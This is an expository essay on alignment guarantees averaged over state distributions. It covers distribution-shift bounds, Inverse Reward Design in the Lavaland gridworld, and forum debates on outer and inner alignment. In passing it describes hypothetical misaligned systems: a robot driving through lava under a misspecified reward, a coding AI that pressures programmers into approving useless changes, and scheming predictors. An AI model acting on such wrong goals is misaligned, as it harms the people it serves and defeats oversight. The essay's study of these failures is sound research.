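# Alignment criteria defined over a distribution of states, and the states they leave out

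## What a guarantee averaged over states says

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what their designers or users intend. Developers can't observe a system in every situation it will meet, so they check it on a limited set, such as logged conversations, simulated drives or written test problems. They usually report the result as an average. For example, they might report that a chatbot gave an acceptable reply 99.9 per cent of the time, or that the score a robot learned to maximise agreed with human judgement in nearly every comparison. These averages apply to the mix of situations tested, which developers often don't mention and which seldom matches the mix in actual use.

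Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the example of a cow detector trained and tested only on cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Its average score is accurate for grassy pictures but is no evidence of how it will do on sandy ones. Whether such an average can serve as a certificate, meaning sufficient evidence that a system will meet a standard in use, depends on how the mix of situations in use relates to the mix in testing, and much of that relation can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

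### States, policies and where the states come from

The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explain them with a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. A state is everything about a situation that affects what the system should do next. In a simplified version of the example, the state is the robot's battery level, which is either high or low. The robot's actions are to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. The reward is the score that follows an action. The robot gets one point for each can and loses three if the battery dies during a search and a person has to rescue it. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state.

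How often the robot has a low battery depends on its policy. In the book's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, waiting leaves the battery unchanged, while searching sometimes drains it from high to low. The book leaves the probabilities as variables, but suppose that a search on a high battery drains it to low one time in ten, and that a search on a low battery empties it one time in five, after which rescuers recharge it fully. A robot that starts with a high battery and always waits never has a low one. A robot that searches when its battery is high and recharges when it is low has a low battery one step in eleven, and a robot that always searches has a low battery one step in three.

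These shares are state distributions: they give the frequency of each state. The distribution that a policy produces by acting also goes by the name of occupancy measure. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

d^π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s),

where π is the policy, s_t is the state at step t, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. The policy appears in the formula because each action affects the next state. The environment supplies the rest, including the starting state and whatever other people do. The support of a distribution is the set of states to which it gives more than zero probability, and for the robot that always waits, the support contains the high battery and nothing else.

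A language model fits the same scheme. Its state is the whole conversation or work history so far, including its own earlier replies, so the model too has some influence over which states it reaches. The training distribution covers the states a system meets while developers train it, the test distribution covers those it meets while they evaluate it, and the deployment distribution covers those it meets while people use it. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution on which someone checked a criterion and the one the system meets later.

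### The criterion and its consequences

Let ℓ(s) be the loss in state s, a number from 0 for acceptable behaviour to 1 for complete failure, and let d be a state distribution. A typical on-distribution criterion of alignment then reads

Σ_s d(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ ε.

The guarantee is that the expected loss over states drawn from d is at most some small number ε. If the loss is always either 0 or 1, the expected loss is the probability of failure. Current theory on language models often takes this form. *Beyond RLHF* (2025), whose title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback, treats a language model as a policy that maps prompts to responses. It fixes a distribution over prompts at the outset, and the goal is to come as close as possible to an ideal model.

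The same algebra applies when the object under test is not a policy. The loss can instead measure how far a proxy reward (the score that designers specify or optimise) departs from the true reward (the score that would capture what they want), or how far the goal a system has learned departs from the intended goal. Researchers disagree about which states d should cover, but the consequences below hold for any choice.

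Take a single state first. No term in the sum is negative, so the term for that one state cannot exceed ε on its own. Hence d(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ ε, and

ℓ(s) ≤ ε / d(s).

With ε = 0.001, a state that makes up half of d can have a loss of at most 0.002. For a state with probability 0.001 or less, the limit is at least 1, which is the maximum loss, so the criterion permits complete failure there. The same is true of any group of states whose probabilities add up to ε or less. This matters a good deal for language models because hardly any two long conversations are identical, so a single conversation almost always has a probability far below ε. The criterion therefore constrains large groups of conversations without constraining any one of them.

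Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua consider a network that learns to drive by imitating humans. Most of its score comes from routine stretches, such as wide roads where a driver may drift a little to either side. Suppose model A predicts the routine stretches slightly better than model B but has an even chance of hitting a rare hazard. The average can favour A, although A is catastrophically worse at what the designers care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua add that this failure can persist even without estimation or optimisation error, because the distribution gives hazards too little weight. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes a similar point about training in general: good average performance may not meaningfully control the probability of rare and very harmful events.

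Now let the system meet a new distribution q. The density ratio q(s)/d(s) is how many times likelier a state is under q than under d. Suppose that it never exceeds some number C. Then q(s) is at most C · d(s) for every state, and putting the larger number in place of the smaller gives

Σ_s q(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ C · Σ_s d(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ C · ε.

As Chen and colleagues point out for a ratio of this kind, C is never below 1, since both distributions sum to one. When C is 2, the guaranteed limit on expected loss doubles from ε to 2ε. Once C · ε reaches 1, the guarantee is uninformative, because every system has an expected loss of at most 1.

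The derivation assumes that the loss in a given state is the same under both distributions. Statisticians call the corresponding situation in prediction covariate shift. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) illustrates it with hospitals whose patients differ in demographics while the relation between symptoms and disease stays the same. The assumption holds if the state includes everything relevant and nobody alters the policy. It can fail when testers record only part of what matters, or when developers retrain the system after the test, since ℓ is then the loss of the old policy.

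C is harder to establish, because a test on d gives an estimate of ε but no information about q. Analysts therefore often assume a value. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024), for instance, includes the option of assuming that the ratio lies between 1/Γ and Γ, for some chosen Γ above 1, and calculating the worst expected loss within those limits. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logged data without further trials, uses a density ratio that compares the logged data with the states and actions of the best possible policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that nobody can compute this ratio exactly from the data, because nobody knows the best policy in advance. A guarantee of C · ε is therefore only as good as the grounds for C, which are usually an argument about the world in which the system will work.

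If q includes states to which d gives zero probability, there is no finite C. Suppose the robot that always waits on a high battery has a policy of searching until it dies on a low one. Its expected loss over its own states is zero, and it would still be zero if the low-battery rule were the sensible one, to recharge. The criterion therefore doesn't distinguish between the two policies, which differ only when someone switches the robot on with a low battery. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the general result as an impossibility: two problems can agree on all the data from a source distribution and differ where that distribution has zero probability, so no guarantee can rest on source data alone.

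*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a proof that when the density ratio between the best policy and the logged data is infinite, no learning algorithm can be guaranteed to do better than the policy that produced the data.

If only a share m of q falls on states that d never contains, and the density ratio is at most C on the others, the expected loss is at most m + C · ε, since the uncovered states can contribute no more than their own probability. *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (2026) proves a bound of this form for classifiers, with one term for the share of new cases on which the old data are a poor guide and another that multiplies the old error by a factor containing the density ratio. But m and C both depend on the new distribution. The bound also treats every uncovered state as a complete failure, which is pessimistic for many real systems. A less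 pessimistic bound needs a bridge assumption, a premise that links behaviour in tested states to behaviour in untested ones. Bounds that use more than density ratios rest on such premises.

### A worked example

Let ε be 0.001, and suppose that one kind of state has probability 1/10,000 in training and 1/20 in use. Road hazards could be like this for a car that trains mostly on quiet roads and then works in a busy city. Suppose also that the system fails completely on this kind of state. This adds 0.0001 to its average loss in training, and the remaining 0.0009 of permitted loss is spread evenly over all other states in this example.

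| Kind of state | Loss | Probability in training | Contribution in training | Probability in use | Contribution in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare in training | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0500 |
| All others | about 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | 0.95 | 0.0009 |
| Total | | 1 | 0.0010 | 1 | 0.0509 |

The system meets the criterion exactly, but its expected loss in use is about 0.051, about fifty times the certified figure. Nearly all of that loss comes from one kind of state, which accounted for a tenth of the loss in training.

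The general bound is much looser. The rare kind of state is 500 times more likely in use than in training, so C is 500 and the bound allows an expected loss of 0.5. The tenfold difference arises because the bound uses only the largest ratio and doesn't account for how much of the training distribution has that ratio, which here is only 1/10,000. If there were ten such kinds of state, each at 1/10,000 in training and 1/20 in use, complete failure on all ten would give an expected loss of exactly 0.001 in training and 0.5 in use, and the bound would be tight. Giving a better figure than C · ε therefore requires knowing more than C, and detailed knowledge of which states will become more common is often enough.

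### Too few samples, or samples from the wrong place

So far we have assumed that the expected loss under d is known. In practice, testers estimate it from a finite sample, which introduces error. For n independent states, Hoeffding's inequality puts the sample average within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the true expected loss with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 0.014 for ten thousand states and about 0.0014 for a million. More data from d can make the margin as small as desired, though it shrinks slowly.

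Testing on more training states, however, does not close the gap between d and q. In the worked example, the average loss over a growing sample of training states settles at 0.001, while the loss in use is 0.051. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same limit for PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Its guarantees carry over from observed examples to unseen ones only under the same loss and the same distribution.

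People confuse the two gaps partly because both produce failures that the test missed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) separates them by assuming that test and deployment queries come from one distribution, which leaves only the effect of scale. Test sets for language models typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure with a probability of one in a million will probably not occur in a thousand test queries, but it will occur about a thousand times in a billion, even if the distribution doesn't change. The two gaps can also compound. A sample of a billion runs has a fair chance of missing any failure rarer than one in a billion, and the talk *Low probability estimation* gives distribution shift as the main reason to care about failures that rare, because a shift can make them much more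 likely.

Old data can still help after a shift if their support covers the new states. One option is to train the system until ε is small enough that Cε is an acceptable loss. With C at 500, an expected loss of at most 0.01 in use requires an ε of 0.00002, fifty times stricter than the criterion in the example. Another option is importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each old state by its density ratio. Suppose that a million training states from the worked example include 100 of the rare kind, all failures, and 900 failures elsewhere. Each rare failure counts 500 times and each of the others about 0.95 times. The total is roughly 50,900 in a million, or 0.051, which is the correct expected loss in use. Calculating the weights requires knowledge of the new distribution, and without them, more training states would only make the estimate of 0.001 more precise.

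The method has limits even with good weights. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) notes that guarantees for finite samples need the average squared ratio under the old distribution to be finite. This condition often fails in practice, since a few states with very large weights can dominate the estimate. The paper also states a more basic requirement, that every state possible in the new distribution be possible in the old one. The robot that always waits does not meet it, because its logs, however long, contain no low-battery states to reweight.

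## Lavaland: a reward that is right on every training state

A reward function can have the same kind of gap as the waiting robot's logs, even when a designer has written it by hand and checked it on every available map. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass where possible. She expects it to meet only dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward that covers dirt, grass and the target, and the robot behaves correctly on her training maps. It then meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives straight through it. The paper's simulation of this story, Lavaland, is a gridworld, a map of square cells on which the robot moves one cell at a time.

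### Why training can't settle the weight on lava

Alice's reward for a route ξ is the weighted sum w · φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists how many cells of each terrain the route crosses and w lists the terrain weights. On a map without lava, every route crosses zero lava cells, so the lava weight adds nothing to any route's reward. The robot therefore takes the same routes in training whether that weight is −100, 0 or 100. More maps without lava would not help Alice, because her results would fit all three values equally well.

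Suppose Alice's written reward gives a penalty of 1 for each dirt cell, 2 for each grass cell and 0 for lava. On a new map, the robot can take a direct route of four dirt cells and one lava cell, or a detour of seven dirt cells. The direct route has a total penalty of 4 and the detour has 7, so the robot crosses the lava. If Alice's intended penalty for lava is 100, the direct route's total should be 104, which makes the detour better. The robot would have taken the detour with any lava penalty above 3.

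Let the loss in a state be the gap between the written and intended rewards for that cell. Alice's reward then has zero loss in every training state and meets the on-distribution criterion with ε = 0. But lava lies outside the support of the training distribution, so no finite density ratio extends the guarantee to the new map. The lava example therefore also comes up in disputes over which states a definition of alignment should cover. A network's learned goal can be ambiguous in the same way, as in the video game CoinRun.

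### Treating the written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They use the term "inverse reward design" for inferring the true reward from the written one. This inference assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on the maps they have in mind.

Let v be the written weights and w the true ones. Let φ(v) be the average terrain counts that the robot collects on the training map when it plans with v. The probability that a designer with true weights w writes v is then

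P(v | w) = exp(β · w · φ(v)) / Z(w),

where β expresses how good she is at writing rewards, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w · φ(v)) / Z(w).

The prior P(w) describes the robot's uncertainty about the true weights before it receives v, and the posterior P(w | v) describes it after. Suppose v sends the robot around a lawn in training. This would be poor behaviour if the true weights favoured grass, so such weights become less probable. But on the training map, the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes, so the lava weight affects neither the exponential nor Z(w). If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, which shows that the training map left this weight undetermined.

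Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards, and the other treats the robot's training behaviour under v as expert demonstrations.

### Planning for the worst reward

The robot still has to choose a route. Suppose it draws three sets of weights from the posterior, which all give dirt the same reward but give lava rewards of 20, 0 and −20.

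| Sampled cost of lava | Cost of direct route | Cost of detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −16 | 7 |
| 0 | 4 | 7 |
| 20 | 24 | 7 |
| Average | 4 | 7 |
| Worst | 24 | 7 |

A robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the paper's first author, conceded that this can be reasonable, since for all the robot can tell, the new terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it to the gold. *Inverse Reward Design* instead has the robot plan for the worst reward in the sample. The robot then takes the detour, which costs 7 under every sampled reward, because the direct route could cost 24.

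Worst-case planning needs justifying to anyone who thinks agents should maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell's justification on AXRP was that it builds in a belief that some unforeseen outcomes are catastrophic, without requiring the designer to specify a prior with a heavy tail only on the bad side. Worst-case planning therefore adds an assumption about unvisited states that comes from neither the written reward nor the training map.

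The method also needs a reference point. Adding the same constant to every route's reward doesn't change the choice between routes, so the inference leaves the constant arbitrary. But the constant can change which route has the lower worst-case cost. Subtracting 100 from both costs in the row where lava costs 20 gives −76 and −93. The worst cost is then 4 for the direct route and 7 for the detour, so the robot crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell said that his first attempt at worst-case planning failed completely for this reason.

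The remedy is to pick a state or route that all the sampled rewards must score the same, and this choice determines what the robot does when it is unsure. If every reward scores the detour at zero, the direct route scores −17 in the worst case and the robot takes the detour. If every reward scores the direct route at zero, the detour scores −23 in the worst case and the robot drives into the lava. The designer therefore has to specify a sensible fallback.

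Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. A very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is when the reference is its starting position. The average terrain counts from training worked best as a reference, probably because the test maps usually still offered a route like those in training. The robot also avoided lava more reliably when it took the worst reward separately for each cell. A single sample then has to capture the danger of only one terrain, whereas a worst case over the whole route needs a single sample that gives every terrain a low reward.

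### The experiment

The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the share of runs in which a robot touched lava between a robot that took the written reward literally and robots that combined inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

Two versions of the experiment used indicator features, which are ready-made signals for each terrain. In one version, lava had its own indicator, which never came on in training. In the other, the robot had two sensors that agreed about the terrain on every training map. On lava, the first sensor registered grass and the second registered the target. Both readings had occurred in training, but never in that combination, and a robot whose reward relied on the second sensor would head for the lava. Worst-case planning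 favours a target on which both sensors agree.

In the other two versions, the robot could not observe the terrain directly. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and none of them stood for lava. In the raw-observation version, the designer fitted a reward that was a linear function of these numbers, using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. In the classifier version, she trained a classifier to sort cells into those three categories and defined her reward on its output.

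With indicator features, the robots that used inverse reward design touched lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal robot did. The results were similar with raw observations, although the designer had built no signal for lava. All methods did worse with classifier features. The paper plots the shares but doesn't print their values. The plot's scale runs to 40 per cent for indicator features and 80 per cent for latent ones.

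Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons for the classifier results. First, a classifier with three categories has to put lava in one of them, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one lava cell on a map as the target. The planner then received a familiar, highly valued state in place of a new one, so it had no reason to be cautious about that cell. Second, the inference was harder because the classified terrain is a non-linear function of the raw numbers. It had to find a linear reward that matched the training behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

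### When the new terrain is good

A robot that plans for the worst reward also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as the paper's example of a giant pot of gold. In the table, if lava really has a reward of +20, the robot that goes around it misses out on 23 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would need to ask the designer more questions.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) developed such questions in *Active Inverse Reward Design*. In their example, Alice's flight-shopping program picks the right flight in training, but she has forgotten to penalise overnight flights. The system asks her to choose between two rewards, one of which would buy a cheap overnight flight and the other a more expensive daytime one. Neither flight is the best available, so her original reward didn't show which of the two she preferred, but her answer does. In simulations,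 a series of such questions led to better choices in new environments than inverse reward design alone. But Mindermann and colleagues state that the questions cannot be used to infer the weight of a feature absent from the training environment, and they give lava as the example.

Another approach changes the training maps. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) have the system propose the environments in which the designer's next revision would be most informative. In a simplified driving task, this exposed reward failures sooner and improved behaviour in held-out environments faster. The system draws its proposals from a development set too large for the designer to test exhaustively, so it can find a rare hazard in that set. But He and Dragan warn of unanticipated failures if the deployment environments differ drastically from the development set.

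In *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) has the robot ask the questions while it is in use. The robot collects the environments it meets into batches and asks about each batch, so it can learn a new feature's weight after the feature appears. In one gridworld test where every batch introduced new features, the robot reached optimal behaviour after about 40 updates to its posterior, compared with at most 30 when all the features were present from the start. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions, which would be harder for a human designer. Until the answers arrived, the robot relied on cautious planning, which sometimes kept it close to its starting point. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and adds that a planner with a high enough penalty for uncertainty could prefer a harmful action whose reward is certain.

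When no further answers are available, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much a policy could lose under any of the rewards that the evidence leaves open. For a planning problem, a policy's loss under one of these rewards is how far it falls short of the best policy for that reward. They choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest. An arbitrary constant cancels out of the loss, so this criterion needs no reference point. It also counts missed opportunities.

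Applying the criterion to the table gives a different answer from worst-case planning. The direct route loses at most 17, when lava carries a penalty of 20, and the detour loses at most 23, when lava is a magic carpet. A robot that must take one of the two would cross the lava. Its possible loss of 17 reflects how little the training maps reveal about this decision. If the evidence ruled out the magic carpet, the detour would lose at most 3 and the robot would go round. Lazzati and Metelli point out that in some problems even the best choice has an unacceptably large worst-case loss, and that the designer must then collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee. Their algorithm compares two given policies, and they have not tested it on navigation.

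### When the true reward is outside the family

The posterior can only contain rewards that the designer has allowed for. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used linear rewards, and note that if Lavaland encoded terrain as red, green and blue colour values, probably no linear reward would come close to the true one. The robot could then be cautious about every reward in its sample and still not account for the true reward.

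*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a model of a robot following orders. It shows that if the robot's model of a person's preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot keeps taking suboptimal actions with positive probability indefinitely. Hadfield-Menell said on the AXRP podcast that including irrelevant features does less harm, because the robot eventually rules them out. This favours giving the robot a larger family of possible rewards, but the designer must then provide more information before the robot becomes useful.

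Mindermann and colleagues found that their system could infer quadratic rewards, which include interactions between features, from questions that mentioned only linear ones. When they wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, the posterior became narrow but the system performed poorly in new environments. A narrow posterior is therefore weak evidence that the robot has found the right reward.

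Neural networks allow much larger families of rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns a posterior over rewards from expert demonstrations, the first of its kind to train on raw pixels. Its agents scored about as well in the video games Pong and Space Invaders as those of a strong method that learns no posterior, but the tests did not measure caution in unfamiliar states.

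Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect of caution in gridworld tests where the demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells on each map. They compared a policy that maximised the average return over the posterior with a cautious one that maximised the average over its worst tenth. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy 100, caution lowered the true return from 70.8 to 66.9. It raised the worst-tenth return only from 49.0 to 49.7, a difference well within the margin of error. With a slower and more accurate way of sampling the posterior, caution did not lower the true return, and it raised the worst-tenth return from 59.9 to 62.1. The policy with the highest true return scored −4.1 on the worst-tenth measure because it did not avoid uncertain cells, so a cautious planner would have rejected it.

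With the larger family, the result still depends on where the data come from. Bajgar and colleagues train the posterior only on states they have data for, and recommend adding states that the expert never visited, for example from the learner's own attempts at the task.

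## Which states a definition of alignment should cover

Alice's reward made no errors on her training maps. Whether it was aligned depends on which states the definition of alignment covers, a question several alignment researchers debated in late 2020 on the linked forums LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Much of the debate concerned the phrase "infinite data". Researchers use it to set aside errors caused by having too few examples, but it doesn't specify where the examples come from.

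### Outer and inner alignment

The phrase appears in definitions by Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who split alignment into an outer and an inner problem. On AXRP, he described outer alignment as the problem of matching the training loss function to what people want. Inner alignment is the problem of matching the objective the trained model ends up following to that loss function. Inner alignment originally applied only to mesa-optimisers, which are trained models that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Many researchers now use the term more loosely, for any system that pursues the wrong thing once circumstances change.

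In November 2020, Hubinger published definitions to clear up the confusion. He called an objective outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and infinite data, is aligned with human intentions. He called a model robust if it performs well on its training objective in deployment, on data unlike the training data. Under these definitions, outer alignment depends only on the objective, and a model that performs well on that objective in training but poorly in deployment lacks robustness.

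A reader asked which distribution the infinite data came from. Hubinger added in a footnote that the model must have optimal loss "on all data points that it ever encounters", and confirmed that this included deployment. For reinforcement learning, he required the best policy in the environment the system actually experiences.

Under this footnote, whether Alice's reward is outer aligned depends on the maps the robot later encounters. The reward is outer aligned if the robot only ever encounters dirt and grass, but not if someone eventually puts it on a map where the shortest route crosses lava, because the best policy for her written reward takes that route.

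### Data a model meets and data it could meet

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked whether Hubinger meant all the data that a model could ever encounter. A model receives only finitely many inputs in its lifetime, so a table of the right answers to those inputs would have optimal loss, whatever it listed for other inputs. Hubinger replied that "could" was stronger than he needed and harder to define, because it relies on a claim about what would have happened.

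Another commenter thought this didn't answer Ngo's objection. The table is always among the optimal models, yet few people would say it is trying to do what they want. If the table doesn't count as aligned, no objective can be outer aligned, since Hubinger's definition requires every optimal model to be aligned.

There is still a good case for Hubinger's answer. His record of inputs includes deployment, so the table gives the right answer every time anyone uses it, and its bad entries never do any harm. Adding inputs that could have occurred but didn't would require deciding which unrealised histories count, such as one in which Alice sends the robot to a volcano. But nobody has the full record until the system's last day of use, which is too late to certify it. Hubinger also accepted that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that outer alignment starts to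 break down as a concept in such cases.

### How much data from each distribution

Shortly before Hubinger published his definitions, John Wentworth (2020), in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, had built the training distribution into the definition. For a system that stops learning before use, he calls an objective outer aligned if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. Let

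π* = argmax_π E_train[Σ_t r_t | π]

be the policy with the highest expected total reward over the training distribution, where r_t is the reward at step t. Suppose that training produces a policy that behaves badly in use. If it scores as well as π* in training, then the objective gives top marks to a bad policy, and outer alignment has failed. If it scores lower, the training process has failed to find the best policy. Wentworth concludes that once outer alignment holds, inner alignment can fail only because optimisation is imperfect.

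Wentworth illustrates this with evolution as a training process that selects for reproduction. Birth control pills did not exist in the ancestral environment, so a desire for them did not reduce reproduction there. He therefore classes their use today as an outer failure, a mismatch between reproductive success then and now. His typical example of an inner failure is a greedy gene, which exploits a weakness in the selection process by raising its own chance of being inherited while doing some harm to the organism.

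Ngo objected that Wentworth's definition would make nearly every problem in deployment an outer alignment failure, because no training environment matches deployment exactly. A commenter gave an extreme example in which someone adds a 0 to every training input and a 1 to every deployment input. Some policy will behave well on inputs marked 0 and badly on inputs marked 1, so the objective fails Wentworth's test whatever it rewards. Wentworth replied that the system's design has to be robust to the shifts that people care about, and pointed to methods that learn causal structure. His definition does make designers responsible for their training data as well as their reward. That suits Alice's case, because she might have noticed her mistake if the training data had included a single map with lava.

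In the comments, a defender of Hubinger's definition argued that infinite data removes any need to generalise. Wentworth answered that no amount of data from one distribution fixes errors on another, as in the earlier worked example. The defender then said that the infinite data came from both training and deployment. But someone still has to choose the mix, and Wentworth pointed out that a mix with 25 per cent training data would have a different optimal policy from one with 98 per cent. Both amounts could even be infinite while the share of deployment data shrinks to zero, and the best policy would then be whatever is best on the training distribution alone.

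Hubinger thought this applied only to reinforcement learning. He said that in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, perfect loss means being right on every example, however rare. Wentworth's counterexample was a model that predicts cancer from MRI scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer, so in infinite data the same image would appear with both labels. The model has to give whichever answer is right more often, and that answer can differ between training and deployment.

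Suppose that 30 per cent of training patients with a certain image have cancer, but 80 per cent of deployment patients with the same image do.

| Share of these images from training | Patients with cancer in the mix | Best answer | Errors on these images in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 31% | No cancer | 80% |
| 25% | 67.5% | Cancer | 20% |

The best answer changes when the training share falls below 60 per cent. A model that outputs a probability has the same problem. With a training share of 98 per cent, it would output 31 per cent, but the correct figure in deployment is 80 per cent.

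Hubinger's reply works if the state includes everything that determines the right answer. A perfect model that also knew the patient's biopsy result would be right on every case, so the mix of cases would make no difference. Hubinger said he intended this, because he wanted a definition that eliminated generalisation problems. Wentworth answered that a definition should separate those problems from others, and that Hubinger's worked only where they never arose. He added that real learners treat many different images as alike, so the same conflict occurs in finite data without exact repeats. Wentworth's argument seems stronger for systems that people actually train.

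In an update to the post, he wrote that Hubinger and Ngo exclude generalisation errors from outer alignment by definition. He conceded that this was a reasonable way to divide the subject, though he found the names misleading. In their terms, his claim is that outer alignment, full optimisation and the absence of generalisation error together produce alignment.

### One criterion for training and another for use

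Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, proposed a different split, in which outer alignment means that the reward function encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment, or robustness, means that the learned policy behaves well on the deployment distribution. Only the deployment criterion matters in the end, and the training criterion is useful as a way of meeting it. Shah also offered a weaker version, which requires good behaviour in training but only non-catastrophic behaviour in deployment. Developers would then use the training criterion to establish that the system is useful and the deployment criterion to establish that it is safe.

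Shah used Lavaland to show the problem with leaving the distribution vague. His example has a reward that gives +100 for lava and a policy that walks through lava whenever it can. If outer alignment is judged on infinite data from the training distribution alone, the data contains no lava, so the reward counts as outer aligned. The policy counts as inner aligned too, because Hubinger had summarised inner alignment as good behaviour according to the reward function. If the data covers all possible distributions, the reward is not outer aligned, but anyone who proposes a reward must then defend it for every possible situation. Shah preferred to make unfamiliar situations part of inner alignment, so that outer alignment becomes a property of behaviour in training, which is easier to check.

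Under Shah's split, the +100 reward still passes the training criterion, and the robot fails the deployment criterion once its owner sends it to a map with lava. Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a reason to pass such a reward, which is that people care about what caused the misbehaviour. Once training has stopped, the score the reward function would give in a new state can't have affected the policy. The misbehaviour comes from the rewards the policy received in training and how it generalises from them.

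This argument holds for a neural network that developers train and then freeze. If there is no lava in training, the reward for lava has no effect on the network. But Alice's robot uses her written reward each time it plans a route, so the weight on lava determines whether it crosses. A reward used for planning therefore has to be right on every state the planner may evaluate, whereas only the training states matter for a frozen network. The reward for lava would also matter for the network if developers kept training it during use.

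It can also be unclear what the reward is in a new state. Shah later gave the example of an AI system that writes changes to a program, which human programmers approve if they are useful. The programmers always judge correctly during training, but once the system is in use, it forces people to spend their days approving useless changes. If the reward was for usefulness, it was correct and the system learned the wrong goal, but if it was for approval, the reward itself was wrong. Both descriptions give the same scores throughout training, so someone has to decide what the reward would have been in other states. Shah concluded that sorting failures into outer and inner is often misguided, and that the two ideas are more useful as parts of a plan for building a system.

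*An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* makes a related objection to that framework. The training objective ranks whole systems, while a model's internal objective ranks the actions available to the model. Saying that the two agree "across distributions" therefore requires a rule for comparing them, which the framework doesn't provide.

### No optimum without a distribution

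Lukas Finnveden defended much of Hubinger's approach in *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*. He argues that a model that answers every science question correctly cannot work against its users, because changing any answer would make it wrong. He says it is very hard to tell whether a model is optimal in this sense, since it could do well on training and validation data and fail only in deployment. He also notes that "optimal" is undefined until someone chooses a distribution of data as well as a loss function.

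The choice of states is easy in some tasks. A program can check who won a game of chess, and when people label images, one can ask what they would have said about a new one. Neither approach works for a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which learned from a large body of unlabelled text. That text is tiny compared with the set of possible prompts, so calling an answer to a new prompt optimal means assuming some imaginary source of further text.

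Finnveden considers several distributions, including a universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable source of data and favours simple ones. He rejects it because of an argument that it gives weight to scheming predictors, which would leave almost no objective outer aligned. He also considers how humans would generalise from the text, but wants a definition that still works for systems far beyond human ability.

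Finnveden's most developed proposal starts from a past date and considers every way history could have gone from there through quantum chance. It keeps the histories in which, by 2020, someone trained a model like GPT-3 on the same text, and forms the distribution from the text that researchers in those histories held back from training. Finnveden admits this is contrived. But anyone who calls an answer to an unseen prompt optimal relies on a distribution of this kind, usually without naming it.

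### Four possible scopes

To compare the positions in this dispute, let ℓ_π(s) be the loss of policy π in state s, and let ε be the largest acceptable loss. An alignment criterion could have one of four scopes.

- **The training distribution:** Σ_s d_train(s) · ℓ_π(s) ≤ ε, where d_train is the training distribution.
- **The states actually met:** ℓ_π(s_t) ≤ ε for t = 1, …, T, where s_1, …, s_T are all the states that the system meets in its life.
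- **Every state the system could reach:** ℓ_π(s) ≤ ε for every s in R. Here R contains each state that some policy would reach with more than zero probability in some environment on a list E.
- **Every state:** ℓ_π(s) ≤ ε for every s in S, where S is the set of all states that anyone can describe.

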